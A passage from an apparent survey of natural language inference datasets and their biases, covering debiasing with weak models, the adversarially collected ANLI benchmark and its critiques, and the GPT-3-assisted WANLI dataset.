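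The objection doesn't apply to the plain product or to confidence regularisation, which have no such setting to tune. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) avoids the problem by choosing its settings on hard MultiNLI items, those a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, and keeping the same settings for HANS.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the weak model's designer has to know what the test will contain, because the model's features come close to describing the three HANS heuristics. Clark and colleagues reply that they use only general knowledge of a strategy the main model is likely to adopt, not examples resembling the test. This distinction is fair, but the method still doesn't help with a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

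*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) gives a better reply by using a weak model that learns the shortcut from ordinary training. The weak model is TinyBERT, a very small network trained on MultiNLI, and the assumption is that a model with so little capacity will learn mostly shortcuts. TinyBERT labeled nearly all the entailed HANS pairs as entailment but got at most 1.3% of the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs right, so it had learned the overlap heuristic without being specifically trained to use it.

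A BERT Base trained in a product of experts with TinyBERT scored about 68% on HANS, as high as Clark and colleagues' version with hand-picked features, but its accuracy on the mismatched half of MultiNLI fell by 3.7 points. Adding the ordinary loss reduced that drop to 1.3 points without lowering the overall HANS score, although accuracy on the non-entailed pairs fell from 55% to 41%. Researchers still have to choose how weak the weak model, here TinyBERT, should be, because a stronger one would also solve pairs by valid inference and the main model would then learn less from those pairs.

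No method of this kind can create a signal that the data lack. He and colleagues point out that if a cue gives the right label on every training pair, a weak model that uses the cue perfectly leaves the main model with a gradient of zero. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that this limit matters in practice. The product raised the HANS accuracy of their recurrent model, which is similar to ESIM, only from 50.6% to 53.7%, while McCoy and colleagues' added pairs took ESIM almost to 100%.

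### Adding meaning representations to the input

Another way to help a model that ignores sentence structure is to add that structure to its input. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, tried this with Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of the concepts in a sentence and the roles they play. A passive sentence and its active counterpart should have much the same graph, so AMR ought to help with the pairs on which BERT does worst.

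They used an automatic parser to turn every sentence into a graph, then fine-tuned BERT Base on MultiNLI with the graphs added, averaging the results over ten runs. They also gave the graphs to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in a prompt with no solved examples.

| Model and input | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 84% | 52% |
| BERT, text and AMR written out as text | 83% | 47% |
| BERT, text and AMR as a graph | 84% | 49% |
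| GPT-4o, text only | 91% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, text and AMR | 75% | 87% |
| GPT-4o, AMR only | 68% | 70% |

The graphs didn't help BERT, which is consistent with the other retraining results. However the input represents sentence structure, MultiNLI still contains very few pairs where using that structure helps a model predict the label.

GPT-4o gained five points on HANS but lost 16 on MultiNLI. Min and colleagues found that the graphs made it reject more pairs of every kind, because two sentences with the same meaning can have graphs that differ in detail. A model can score higher on HANS by answering "no" more often when sentences look alike.

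## ANLI: examples written to fool a model

HANS tests three shortcuts that McCoy and colleagues already suspected, and most debiasing methods need someone to describe the shortcut in advance. Nie and colleagues instead paid people to find whatever mistakes a trained model would make. They added the resulting pairs to the training data, trained a new model and had people look for its mistakes too. Three rounds produced Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which has a separate test set for each round (A1, A2 and A3).

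### One round of collection

A worker on Mechanical Turk received a premise of several sentences and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The instructions described the labels much as MultiNLI's had. After each attempt, the worker saw the model's probability for each label. If the model predicted the target label, the worker tried again, up to a limit of five attempts in round 1 and ten in the later rounds.

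One premise from round 1 describes a Mexican newspaper editor and mentions his assassination. Asked for a hypothesis that the premise entails, the worker wrote that another individual had "laid waste to" him. BERT, the target model in that round, predicted neutral. Workers had to explain each example that fooled the model, and this worker guessed that BERT didn't recognise the phrase.

Other people, called verifiers, then labelled each hypothesis that had fooled the model. Nie and colleagues accepted the pair if two verifiers agreed with the writer, and brought in a third if the first two disagreed. Writers earned a bonus for every pair that passed. If two verifiers agreed on a different label, their label replaced the writer's, but the pair could appear only in the training set. Nie and colleagues discarded pairs on which nobody agreed.

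The development and test sets contain only verified mistakes by the target model. The training set also includes the hypotheses that the model labelled correctly, which nobody checked. The published error rates imply that verified mistakes make up only about 6% of the 162,865 training pairs.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT Large | RoBERTa Large (several) | RoBERTa Large (several) | RoBERTa Large (several) |
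| Target's training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, A1 | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, A1, A2 | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, A1, A2 |
| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides, RTE | Wikipedia |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 | 19,920 |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Hypotheses that fooled the model | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
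| Verified error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Median attempts | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. In rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models with different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single training run.

Verification removed 38% of the hypotheses that fooled BERT in round 1 and about half of those that fooled the models in later rounds. Many apparent mistakes by the models were therefore pairs whose intended label other people didn't accept. Agreement on the final test pairs, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.74 in round 1, 0.67 in round 2 and 0.68 in round 3, similar to SNLI's 0.70. This comparison favours ANLI, though, because its test pairs had already passed verification.

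### How much of the error rate comes from genre

The verified error rate fell from 18.3% to 8.1% when RoBERTa replaced BERT as the target. Some of that fall may come from raising the limit on attempts from five to ten. A worker stuck on a difficult premise could then add more failed attempts to the count, which lowers the rate even if the model is no better.

Rounds 2 and 3 had the same limit, so they are easier to compare. The overall rate rose slightly, from 8.1% to 8.6%, although the round 3 models had more training data. But round 3 also added new genres, and on Wikipedia alone the rate fell to 6.9%. Wikipedia supplied about a fifth of the round 3 pairs, so the rate on the other sources must have been about 9.0%.

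People therefore fooled the round 3 models about 30% more often outside Wikipedia. With 100,000 hypotheses, that gap is too large to be chance, but unfamiliar text may not fully explain it. RoBERTa had trained on Wikipedia text in FEVER, A1 and A2, while its training text from other genres came mainly from MultiNLI. The other sources may also give people more material for writing difficult hypotheses. Comparing the results with those of a model trained mostly on those sources would have helped separate the two explanations, but Nie and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

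Besides its genre, ANLI's text is unfamiliar in the length of its premises and its use of numbers. In each round, at least 98% of the development premises are longer than 20 words, compared with 14% in SNLI and under 40% in MultiNLI. Numbers appear in 30% of A1 hypotheses but only 8% to 9% of MultiNLI's, probably because Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates.

### The original scores

The table gives test accuracy for the models that Nie and colleagues trained, with MultiNLI's matched development set for comparison. The three labels are balanced in each set, so guessing would score about 33%. These models are now old. In 2020, even GPT-3 scored little better than chance on ANLI.

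| Model | Training data | A1 | A2 | A3 | MultiNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0% (target) | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, A1 | 68.7% | 19.3% (target) | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, A1, A2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% (target) | 91.0% |
| BERT | All of these and A3 | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
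| RoBERTa | All of these and A3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| XLNet | All of these and A3 | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |

A1 consists of pairs that this BERT model got wrong, so its score of zero there doesn't measure how difficult the pairs are. The target scores on A2 and A3 are above zero only because several RoBERTa models took turns as the target, and one can be right where another was wrong. These scores are still far below chance, so Nie and colleagues reasonably conclude that the workers found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models rather than accidents of one training run.

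The selection also affects models that were never the target. Let *T* be the target and *G* some other model. On the test set, *G*'s accuracy is

P(*G* right | *T* wrong) = 1 − P(both wrong) / P(*T* wrong)

Suppose the target model mislabels 100 of 1,000 valid pairs, and those 100 become the test set. A second model also mislabels 100 of the 1,000, including 70 in the test set, so it scores 30%. A third mislabels 150, but only 40 of those are in the test set, so it scores 60%. The third model scores higher despite making more mistakes overall because fewer of them overlap with the target's.

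Something similar happened with BERT and RoBERTa. When both had trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored four points higher on MultiNLI but lower on A2 (25.4% against 28.9%) and A3 (22.1% against 28.8%). RoBERTa models were the targets in those rounds, and other RoBERTa models tend to make the same mistakes. If the scores are independent, the A2 gap has a standard error of about 2 points and could by itself be chance, but the A3 gap is nearly four standard errors.

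Even after training on ANLI, a model remains at a disadvantage on examples written to fool it. With all the training data, RoBERTa beats BERT by 16 points on A1, where BERT was the target, but by less than a point on A2 and A3, where RoBERTa was the target. XLNet, which was never a target, has the best score on both A2 and A3.

Nie and colleagues conclude that each round is harder than the last. Scores for models trained on all the data fall from A1 to A3, but the target model and the mix of genres also changed between rounds. BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored almost exactly the same on A2 and A3, so A3 was no harder than A2 for that model.

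### Clues in the hypotheses

A worker who sees the model's answers has a reason to avoid obvious clues. If the model has learned that "nobody" signals contradiction, a contradiction containing "nobody" won't fool it. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone to measure what clues remained.

| Input | Training data | A1 | A2 | A3 | SNLI | MultiNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
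| Both sentences | All | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Hypothesis only | All | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| Hypothesis only | SNLI, MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 71.8% | 62.0% |
| Both sentences | ANLI only | 71.3% | 43.3% | 43.0% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Hypothesis only | ANLI only | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% | 47.0% | 51.9% |

The clues that a model learns from SNLI and MultiNLI give roughly chance accuracy on ANLI. But ANLI has its own clues. A hypothesis-only model trained on ANLI scores 10 to 13 points above chance on A2 and A3, and including the premise adds less than three points.

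Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the test pairs are too difficult for the full model. They rejected poor training data as an explanation because RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone reached about 86% on MultiNLI. That is a fair argument about the training data as a whole, but it doesn't show where the accuracy on A2 and A3 comes from. RoBERTa's score on A3 rose from 22.1% to 44.4% with the extra training data, and a model could have come close to the higher score by learning how workers phrase their hypotheses.

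The two models may be right about different pairs, so their similar overall scores don't prove that the full model ignores the premise. The selection effect may also lower the full model's score, because workers were trying to fool models that read both sentences.

The new clues may be a by-product of workers trying to fool the model. One A1 premise says a university hospital "will integrate" three parts of its work. The worker wrote that the hospital had "still not integrated" them, which the premise entails, but BERT labeled it a contradiction. If workers often use negation this way, it becomes a weaker sign of contradiction in ANLI and perhaps a sign of another label. Gururangan and colleagues warned that filtering can backfire in the same way.

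Individual writing habits also seem to matter. Nie and colleagues kept some workers' pairs out of the training data and reported scores on those workers' test pairs separately. RoBERTa trained on all the training data scored 49.7% on these pairs and 53.7% on the whole ANLI test set. BERT scored 5.1 points lower on these pairs than on the whole set, and XLNet 3.1 points lower. Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible, but RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI did no worse on these pairs (31.4%) than on the whole set (31.1%). The gap appears only after training on ANLI, so a few points of the improvement probably come from learning the habits of particular writers.

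### Replacing ordinary pairs with adversarial ones

More training data usually helps, whatever its source, so Nie and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, replacing some SNLI and MultiNLI pairs with ANLI pairs. The scores are for RoBERTa on the development sets. Each replacement row has as many training pairs as the row above it.

| Training data | A1 | A2 | A3 | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
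|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI and MultiNLI | 48.0% | 24.8% | 31.1% | 93.2% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| About a sixth replaced with ANLI | 73.3% | 42.4% | 40.5% | 93.3% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Smaller sample of SNLI and MultiNLI | 45.1% | 26.1% | 27.1% | 92.5% | 89.8% | 89.7% |
| Part of the sample replaced with ANLI | 72.6% | 42.9% | 42.0% | 92.3% | 90.3% | 89.6% |

"Adversarial NLI" concludes that adversarial pairs improve performance, including on SNLI and MultiNLI. The gains on ANLI are large, but the changes on the two older corpora range from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.5, which is within sampling error. A safer reading is that RoBERTa can give up a sixth of its ordinary training pairs without a measurable loss of accuracy on those corpora.

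ANLI also transfers well to MultiNLI. RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored 86.3% on the matched half, 4.5 points below RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, which had almost six times as many pairs. From SNLI and MultiNLI to ANLI, the target drop is 18 to 24 points, depending on the round. If ANLI's writers had used a very different labelling convention, a model trained on their labels should have done much worse on MultiNLI. Differences in convention may still cause errors on particular pairs, and this procedure collects pairs that a model gets wrong.

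One example comes from a short story in A3. The premise is that Greg "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing", and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The gold label is contradiction, since people who say "some" usually mean "not all". The target model, RoBERTa, answered entailment, which is logically correct and fits how SNLI's workers used "some" in entailed hypotheses. Both verifiers agreed with the writer, so the model's answer counts as a mistake.

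Training on ANLI also improved RoBERTa's accuracy on some of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, which alter or generate sentences to target one weakness at a time. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning, and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms with matched premises. It barely changed on negation (61.9% to 62.2%) and word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%), so the RoBERTa scores don't support Nie and colleagues' claim that the training was particularly useful for these two as well.

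### Which inferences fooled which model

In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) examined what kind of reasoning each pair requires. One linguist spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 development pairs, using 40 tags under a few broad headings. A pair could have several tags, but only for reasoning that helped to determine its label. A second expert tagged 200 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 92% of decisions about the broad headings.

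| Kind of inference | Examples | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Dates, ages, counting | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | Negation, comparison, related words | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference | Pronouns, names, family relations | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky | Wordplay, reordered sentences, things left unsaid | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning | Outside facts, what is plausible | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

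Numerical pairs became less common in round 3. Nie and colleagues had already noticed this in a smaller sample of 500 pairs per round, but their paper gives the round 3 share as 17% in the text and 10% in the table. The average printed in the table matches the 10% figure, while the later count of 20.3% is closer to the 17% in the text.

The decline in numerical inferences seems to come almost entirely from the new genres in A3, not from RoBERTa learning to handle numbers and forcing workers to try something else. Numerical inferences appear in 39.7% of all the Wikipedia pairs, but in only 17.2% of the news pairs, 10.5% of the how-to pairs and 3.5% of the fiction pairs. Combined with the figures for A1 and A2, these percentages imply that about 40% of the Wikipedia pairs in A3 were numerical, the same share as in round 1. Workers fooled the model less often on Wikipedia in round 3, so numerical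 mistakes presumably became rarer, but no faster than other kinds.

Genre also accounts for part of the rise in basic inferences. By the same calculation, their share of the Wikipedia pairs grew from 31% in round 1 to 41% in round 2, then stayed at about 42% in round 3. The share was higher among news pairs, at 54.5%, which helped to raise the A3 total.

A target model's scores in its own round don't show much about which inferences are hardest for it, because that set contains only pairs it got wrong. The next table therefore shows the probability each target gave the correct label on other rounds. For the round 2 and 3 targets, it uses one of the several RoBERTa models.

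| Kind of inference | Round 1 BERT on A2 | Round 1 BERT on A3 | Round 2 RoBERTa on A1 | Round 3 RoBERTa on A1 | Round 3 RoBERTa on A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Basic | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Reference | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Tricky | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Reasoning | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

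Tricky inferences were the hardest for BERT and both RoBERTa models on A1. On A2, the round 3 RoBERTa did best on numbers, which fits its large gain on the numerical stress test. But these differences are small compared with the effect of being the model that the examples were written to fool. The round 1 BERT was that model for A1, and it gave the correct label a probability of only 0.10 to 0.13 for every kind of inference.

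The same effect can look like a difference between genres. Williams and colleagues report that the round 3 RoBERTa gave the correct label an average probability of 0.55 on Wikipedia and 0.22 to 0.26 on the other sources, and they call Wikipedia the easiest genre. The Wikipedia figure appears to include pairs from A1 and A2, which were not written to fool this model and for which it had training data. All the pairs from other genres come from A3, which was written to fool it. The estimated figure for the Wikipedia pairs in A3 alone is roughly 0.23, no higher than for the other genres.

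Within the reasoning group, the hardest pairs for the round 3 RoBERTa were those whose plausibility is a matter of opinion. These pairs were about three times as common in A3 as in A1. Some labels also depend on when the worker wrote the pair. In one hypothesis, *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, because films of that name came out in 1978 and 2004. The gold label is entailment, which was correct in 2019 but no longer is.

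### Whether adversarial tests rank models fairly

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to building a test set from the mistakes of a particular model. They argue that it gives researchers an incentive to build models that are different but not better. For example, a researcher could avoid the original model's pretraining data so that the new model makes different mistakes. BERT's lead over RoBERTa on A3 shows that making different mistakes can affect scores more than a real difference in quality does.

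They also argue that the procedure leaves out examples that test skills the target model has already mastered. A new model could lose one of those skills without scoring any lower on the test. This seems right for ANLI on its own, but testing on MultiNLI would probably reveal the loss, and Nie and colleagues report results on both.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the concern about rankings with 18 pretrained models. They used a method called AFLite to remove the easy pairs from existing validation sets, including SNLI's and MultiNLI's, rather than collect new pairs, which would have been expensive.

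For AFLite, Phang and colleagues first fine-tuned an adversary model on a tenth of the training data and used it to turn each pair into a list of numbers. They trained many simple classifiers on these numbers, using random parts of the training set, and removed any validation pair that enough of the classifiers labelled correctly. They repeated this until few easy training pairs were left, then tested separately fine-tuned copies of all 18 models on the remaining validation pairs.

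Most of the models score between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set. None scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa. The models' ranking also depended heavily on which adversary did the filtering. Almost every model fell several places, and none rose, when the adversary was built on the same pretrained network as the model.

Some of these changes in rank are noise. With the strongest adversaries, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few more right or wrong answers could change a model's rank. But noise should move models up as often as down, so it can't explain why models related to the adversary consistently fell.

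Phang and colleagues also found that stronger adversaries left more pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed. A ranking based on such pairs may depend on doubtful labels. This criticism applies less to ANLI because people verified each test pair after it had fooled the model. A high proportion of pairs failed this check, which suggests that it was necessary.

Their evidence on ANLI is more limited. They trained the same models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on ANLI's development sets. On A1, about half performed at chance and the stronger ones did significantly better. On A2 and A3, most models other than the largest DeBERTa ones performed at chance, and RoBERTa Large performed well below it. They draw only tentative conclusions because ANLI had just two kinds of target model. The results suggest that ANLI can distinguish strong models from weak ones as long as none of the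 models tested is closely related to the target.

Bowman and Dahl are more favourable to adversarial competitions, where people try to fool several systems and the organisers compare how hard each one was to fool. ANLI's verified error rates are closer to this than its test scores are, because they count both successful and failed attacks and so are not zero by design. A fair competition would also give every system the same premises, the same pool of workers and the same limit on attempts, which ANLI's rounds did not.

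### Whether adversarial training data helps elsewhere

Critics also worry that people trying to fool a model write strange sentences, so a model trained on them may get worse at ordinary text. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on this. The experiment used a similar collection method, but the task was finding the answer to a question in a short passage rather than NLI.

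Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA (another pretrained model), or ordinary questions with no model involved. All the workers saw passages from the same set of 10,000 and wrote five questions for each. They received the same base pay, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The researchers then built training sets of equal size from the different groups' questions.

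RoBERTa gave the exact answer on adversarial tests from earlier research 6 to 9 percentage points more often when trained on the 11,300 questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions. On ordinary questions from the same experiment, the adversarially trained model did worse, with 67.9% exact answers against 74.4%. Adversarial training also usually lowered scores on 12 other question-answering datasets.

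When Kaushik and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a random sample of the adversarial questions, including those that hadn't fooled BERT, it scored 72.5% on the ordinary questions. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT, rather than from the attempt to fool it. ANLI's training set is closer to the random sample because it also keeps the failed attempts, which may be one reason why adding it didn't lower scores on SNLI or MultiNLI.

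Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, argue that one to three rounds are too few to show the benefits of adversarial data collection. They ran 20 rounds of NLI collection under three conditions: workers wrote hypotheses with no model, tried to fool a fixed model, or tried to fool one retrained after every round. To make 20 rounds affordable, they used only ten premises, all paragraphs from old books, and two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Each condition produced 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 passed verification.

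Three of the researchers wrote 680 test examples and five outside researchers wrote another 320, all about the same ten paragraphs and without a model to fool. After removing 21 examples on which crowd workers disagreed too much, the researchers measured human accuracy at 93.2%.

For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary hypotheses did best. By round 20, the model trained against a changing opponent was ahead, with 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary hypotheses, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. Hypotheses written against an opponent also helped a different model, ALBERT, though by less. ALBERT scored 83.1% with ordinary hypotheses, 84.6% with the fixed opponent and 85.8% with the changing one, which made about 16% fewer errors than ordinary hypotheses did.

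Each adversarial hypothesis cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial hypotheses better value, because accuracy with ordinary ones soon levelled off. They also found the adversarial hypotheses more varied and more complex. The average length rose from 10.1 words with no model to 12.1 with the changing model, and the average reading level rose by one school grade. They count this as an advantage, though one would also expect it if the hypotheses were drifting away from how people normally write.

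A hypothesis-only model scored 75.4% on the ordinary hypotheses and 69.7% on those written against the changing opponent. Wallace and colleagues present the lower score as evidence of fewer artifacts, but most of the difference comes from label balance. Always answering "non-entailment" would have scored 58.5% on the ordinary hypotheses and 54.6% on the others, so the model beat that baseline by 17 and 15 points respectively. Because there are only ten premises, a hypothesis-only model can also learn facts about each paragraph from the training hypotheses, so its score doesn't measure artifacts alone.

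The finding on word overlap is clearer. Among ordinary hypotheses that shared more than 90% of their words with the premise, 54.2% were entailments, compared with 41.5% of all ordinary hypotheses. For hypotheses written against the changing opponent, the figures were 47.3% and 45.4%, so heavy overlap barely helped predict the label.

Even so, after training on these hypotheses, all three final models did about as well on HANS and the mismatched half of MultiNLI as the model they had started from. The advantage on the expert test seems to be limited to new statements about the same ten paragraphs, which agrees with the result from question answering better than the headline figures suggest. About 400 altered MultiNLI sentences taught BERT to handle subject-object swaps, but nearly 7,000 adversarial hypotheses with hardly any overlap clue had no comparable effect on HANS, perhaps because few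 of them used the constructions that HANS tests.

*Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for collecting adversarial data over many rounds, acknowledges that the data may depend too heavily on the target model. It recommends combining adversarial examples with others, preferably naturally occurring ones, to measure both average and worst-case performance. The question-answering experiment gives some support for combining them in training too. When Kaushik and colleagues added the questions that had fooled BERT to 23,100 existing ones, RoBERTa's accuracy on the existing kind was 72.6%, compared with 73.0% when they added ordinary questions instead. But its accuracy on the new ordinary questions was 58.3% with the added adversarial questions and 75.0% with the added ordinary ones, so mixing protected performance only on the kind of question that was already in the mixture.

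## Datasets written with language models

ANLI's workers wrote examples to fool a model. Other researchers tried to improve human-written examples without using a model this way. They changed what workers read, what they typed or how much guidance they received, but the results were mostly negative.

In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) compared five ways of writing premise-hypothesis pairs and collected 8,500 training pairs with each. The baseline copied MultiNLI's procedure, with Wikipedia sentences as premises. One variation used whole paragraphs as premises. Two others pre-filled the text boxes, one with the premise and the other with a similar sentence, so that annotators could edit instead of writing from scratch. In the last, annotators saw a second, similar premise and had to write one hypothesis true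 only of the first premise and one false only of the first.

The researchers mainly wanted data that would prepare a model for other language tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and XLNet on each set, then on each of the eight tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark, and averaged the scores.

| Writing task | Hypothesis-only accuracy | SuperGLUE, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No NLI training | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |
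| Baseline | 57.9% | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Paragraph premises | 48.3% | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Editing the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Editing a similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Contrasting premise (two labels) | 56.9% | 69.2 | 66.3 |

Editing the premise removed most of the clues in the hypotheses, but the resulting pairs were less useful than the baseline's. Bowman and colleagues call their transfer results conclusively negative. None of the variations improved transfer, but the evidence that they hurt it is weaker. About half of the baseline's lead with RoBERTa comes from a single task, the Winograd Schema Challenge, on which few models beat chance. With XLNet, the baseline leads by only 0.4 to 1.4 points.

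Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, collected examples without asking workers to write anything. A program paired similar sentences from news or Wikipedia, or paired an English sentence with a machine translation of its foreign-language counterpart, and workers only chose the label. Each label cost 15 to 17.5 cents, compared with 30 to 40 cents for each written hypothesis, so the same budget bought about twice as many pairs.

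The larger number of pairs didn't make up for their lower quality. When Vania and colleagues used the data to prepare RoBERTa for other tasks, the paired sentences lowered its average score by 3.7 to 5.3 points, while the written ones changed it by half a point at most. Pairing by similarity also strengthened the overlap cue. In the news data, the two sentences of an entailed pair shared 47% of their distinct words, against 22% to 23% for the other labels. In the written news pairs, the figures were 24% and 18%.

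Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, had linguists inspect each week's pairs and adjust the rules for the next week. They banned the words that best predicted each label and paid small bonuses for meeting challenges such as reusing none of the premise's words. The pairs became harder, and their hypotheses revealed less about the label. Models trained on these pairs did somewhat better on HANS's non-entailed overlap and subsequence pairs, but no better on ANLI or the mismatched half of MultiNLI. The linguists' time raised the cost of a pair from about 38 to 50 cents.

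Vania and colleagues suggested that a large language model such as GPT-3 might write pairs from scratch, but warned that this could add biases that are hard to diagnose.

### Finding pairs worth imitating

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) built WANLI (Worker-and-AI NLI) by having GPT-3 write the pairs and people judge them. They began by searching MultiNLI for pairs that are hard for a model to classify.

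They fine-tuned RoBERTa Large on MultiNLI for five epochs (passes through the training data) and saved a copy of the model after each. Let *p*ₑ be the probability that the copy from epoch *e* gives the correct label, and *p̄* the average over all *E* epochs. The pair's variability is the standard deviation

σ = √[ (1/*E*) · Σₑ (*p*ₑ − *p̄*)² ]

The invented figures below are for one pair whose correct label is neutral.

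| Label | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Contradiction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The squared deviations in the neutral row add up to 0.292. Dividing by five gives 0.058, and the square root of that is the variability, 0.24. An easy pair, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99, has a variability of 0.03. A pair the model gets wrong in every epoch also has low variability, because its probability stays near zero.

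Earlier work had found that training on the high-variability pairs, which it called ambiguous, makes models more robust. One possible reason is that pairs contradicting a shortcut take longer to learn, so the model's answer keeps changing during training. A pair could also have high variability because it is ambiguous in the ordinary sense, with no clear right answer, and variability alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

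Liu and colleagues took the most variable quarter of the pairs under each label, leaving out the Telephone genre because its transcripts were hard to read. For each of these 98,176 seed pairs, they found the four pairs with the same label that the fine-tuned RoBERTa represented most similarly. These neighbours tended to involve the same kind of reasoning as the seed, even when the topic differed. In one group, the seed's premise is that a part has a 5% chance of having no defects, and its hypothesis is that the part has a 95% chance of having one. One neighbour has a premise about six states and a hypothesis about the other 44, and another has a premise about the three less crowded seasons and a hypothesis about a crowded summer.

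### From GPT-3's drafts to the finished dataset

The researchers gave Curie, the second-largest version of GPT-3, the five pairs and asked for another with the same relationship. From the group above, it produced "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied". This only required continuing a pattern, not understanding entailment. The model made five attempts per seed.

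The next step was to keep the new pairs that would be ambiguous for RoBERTa. The variability formula doesn't apply directly, because a new pair has no correct label yet and RoBERTa never trained on it. Liu and colleagues therefore ran each new pair through the five saved models, calculated the standard deviation for each label and took the largest, which they call the estimated max variability. If the pair in the table above were new, its value would be 0.24, the largest figure in the last column.

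The estimate from a model that hasn't trained on a pair is a rough substitute for the pair's variability in a model that has. On 3,928 MultiNLI pairs, the two had a correlation of 0.53, so the estimate accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation.

| Stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Correctly formatted pairs from GPT-3 | 372,404 |
| After removing copies and other obvious failures | 287,241 |
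| Half with the highest estimated variability | 143,619 |
| Pairs that workers reviewed | 118,724 |
| Final dataset | 107,885 |

In most of the obvious failures, GPT-3 had repeated the premise as the hypothesis. Two workers then reviewed each remaining pair and could label it as it stood, revise it before labeling it, or discard it. Either worker could discard a pair alone, and 9.1% of the reviewed pairs were discarded. A revision counted only if both workers had revised the pair, and 3.5% of the final pairs contain revised text. The researchers required both workers to revise because workers with more freedom tended to simplify the pairs and reintroduce familiar artifacts.

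When the two workers chose different labels, the researchers picked one at random. They had first considered adding a third vote, and two of them labelled 80 disputed pairs to see whether it would help, but they agreed on only 49%. One such pair has a premise in which violent crime fell "by almost half" and a hypothesis that it did not fall by half. Choosing ambiguous seeds and filtering for ambiguity seem to have produced many ambiguous pairs like this one, as well as pairs that are merely difficult.

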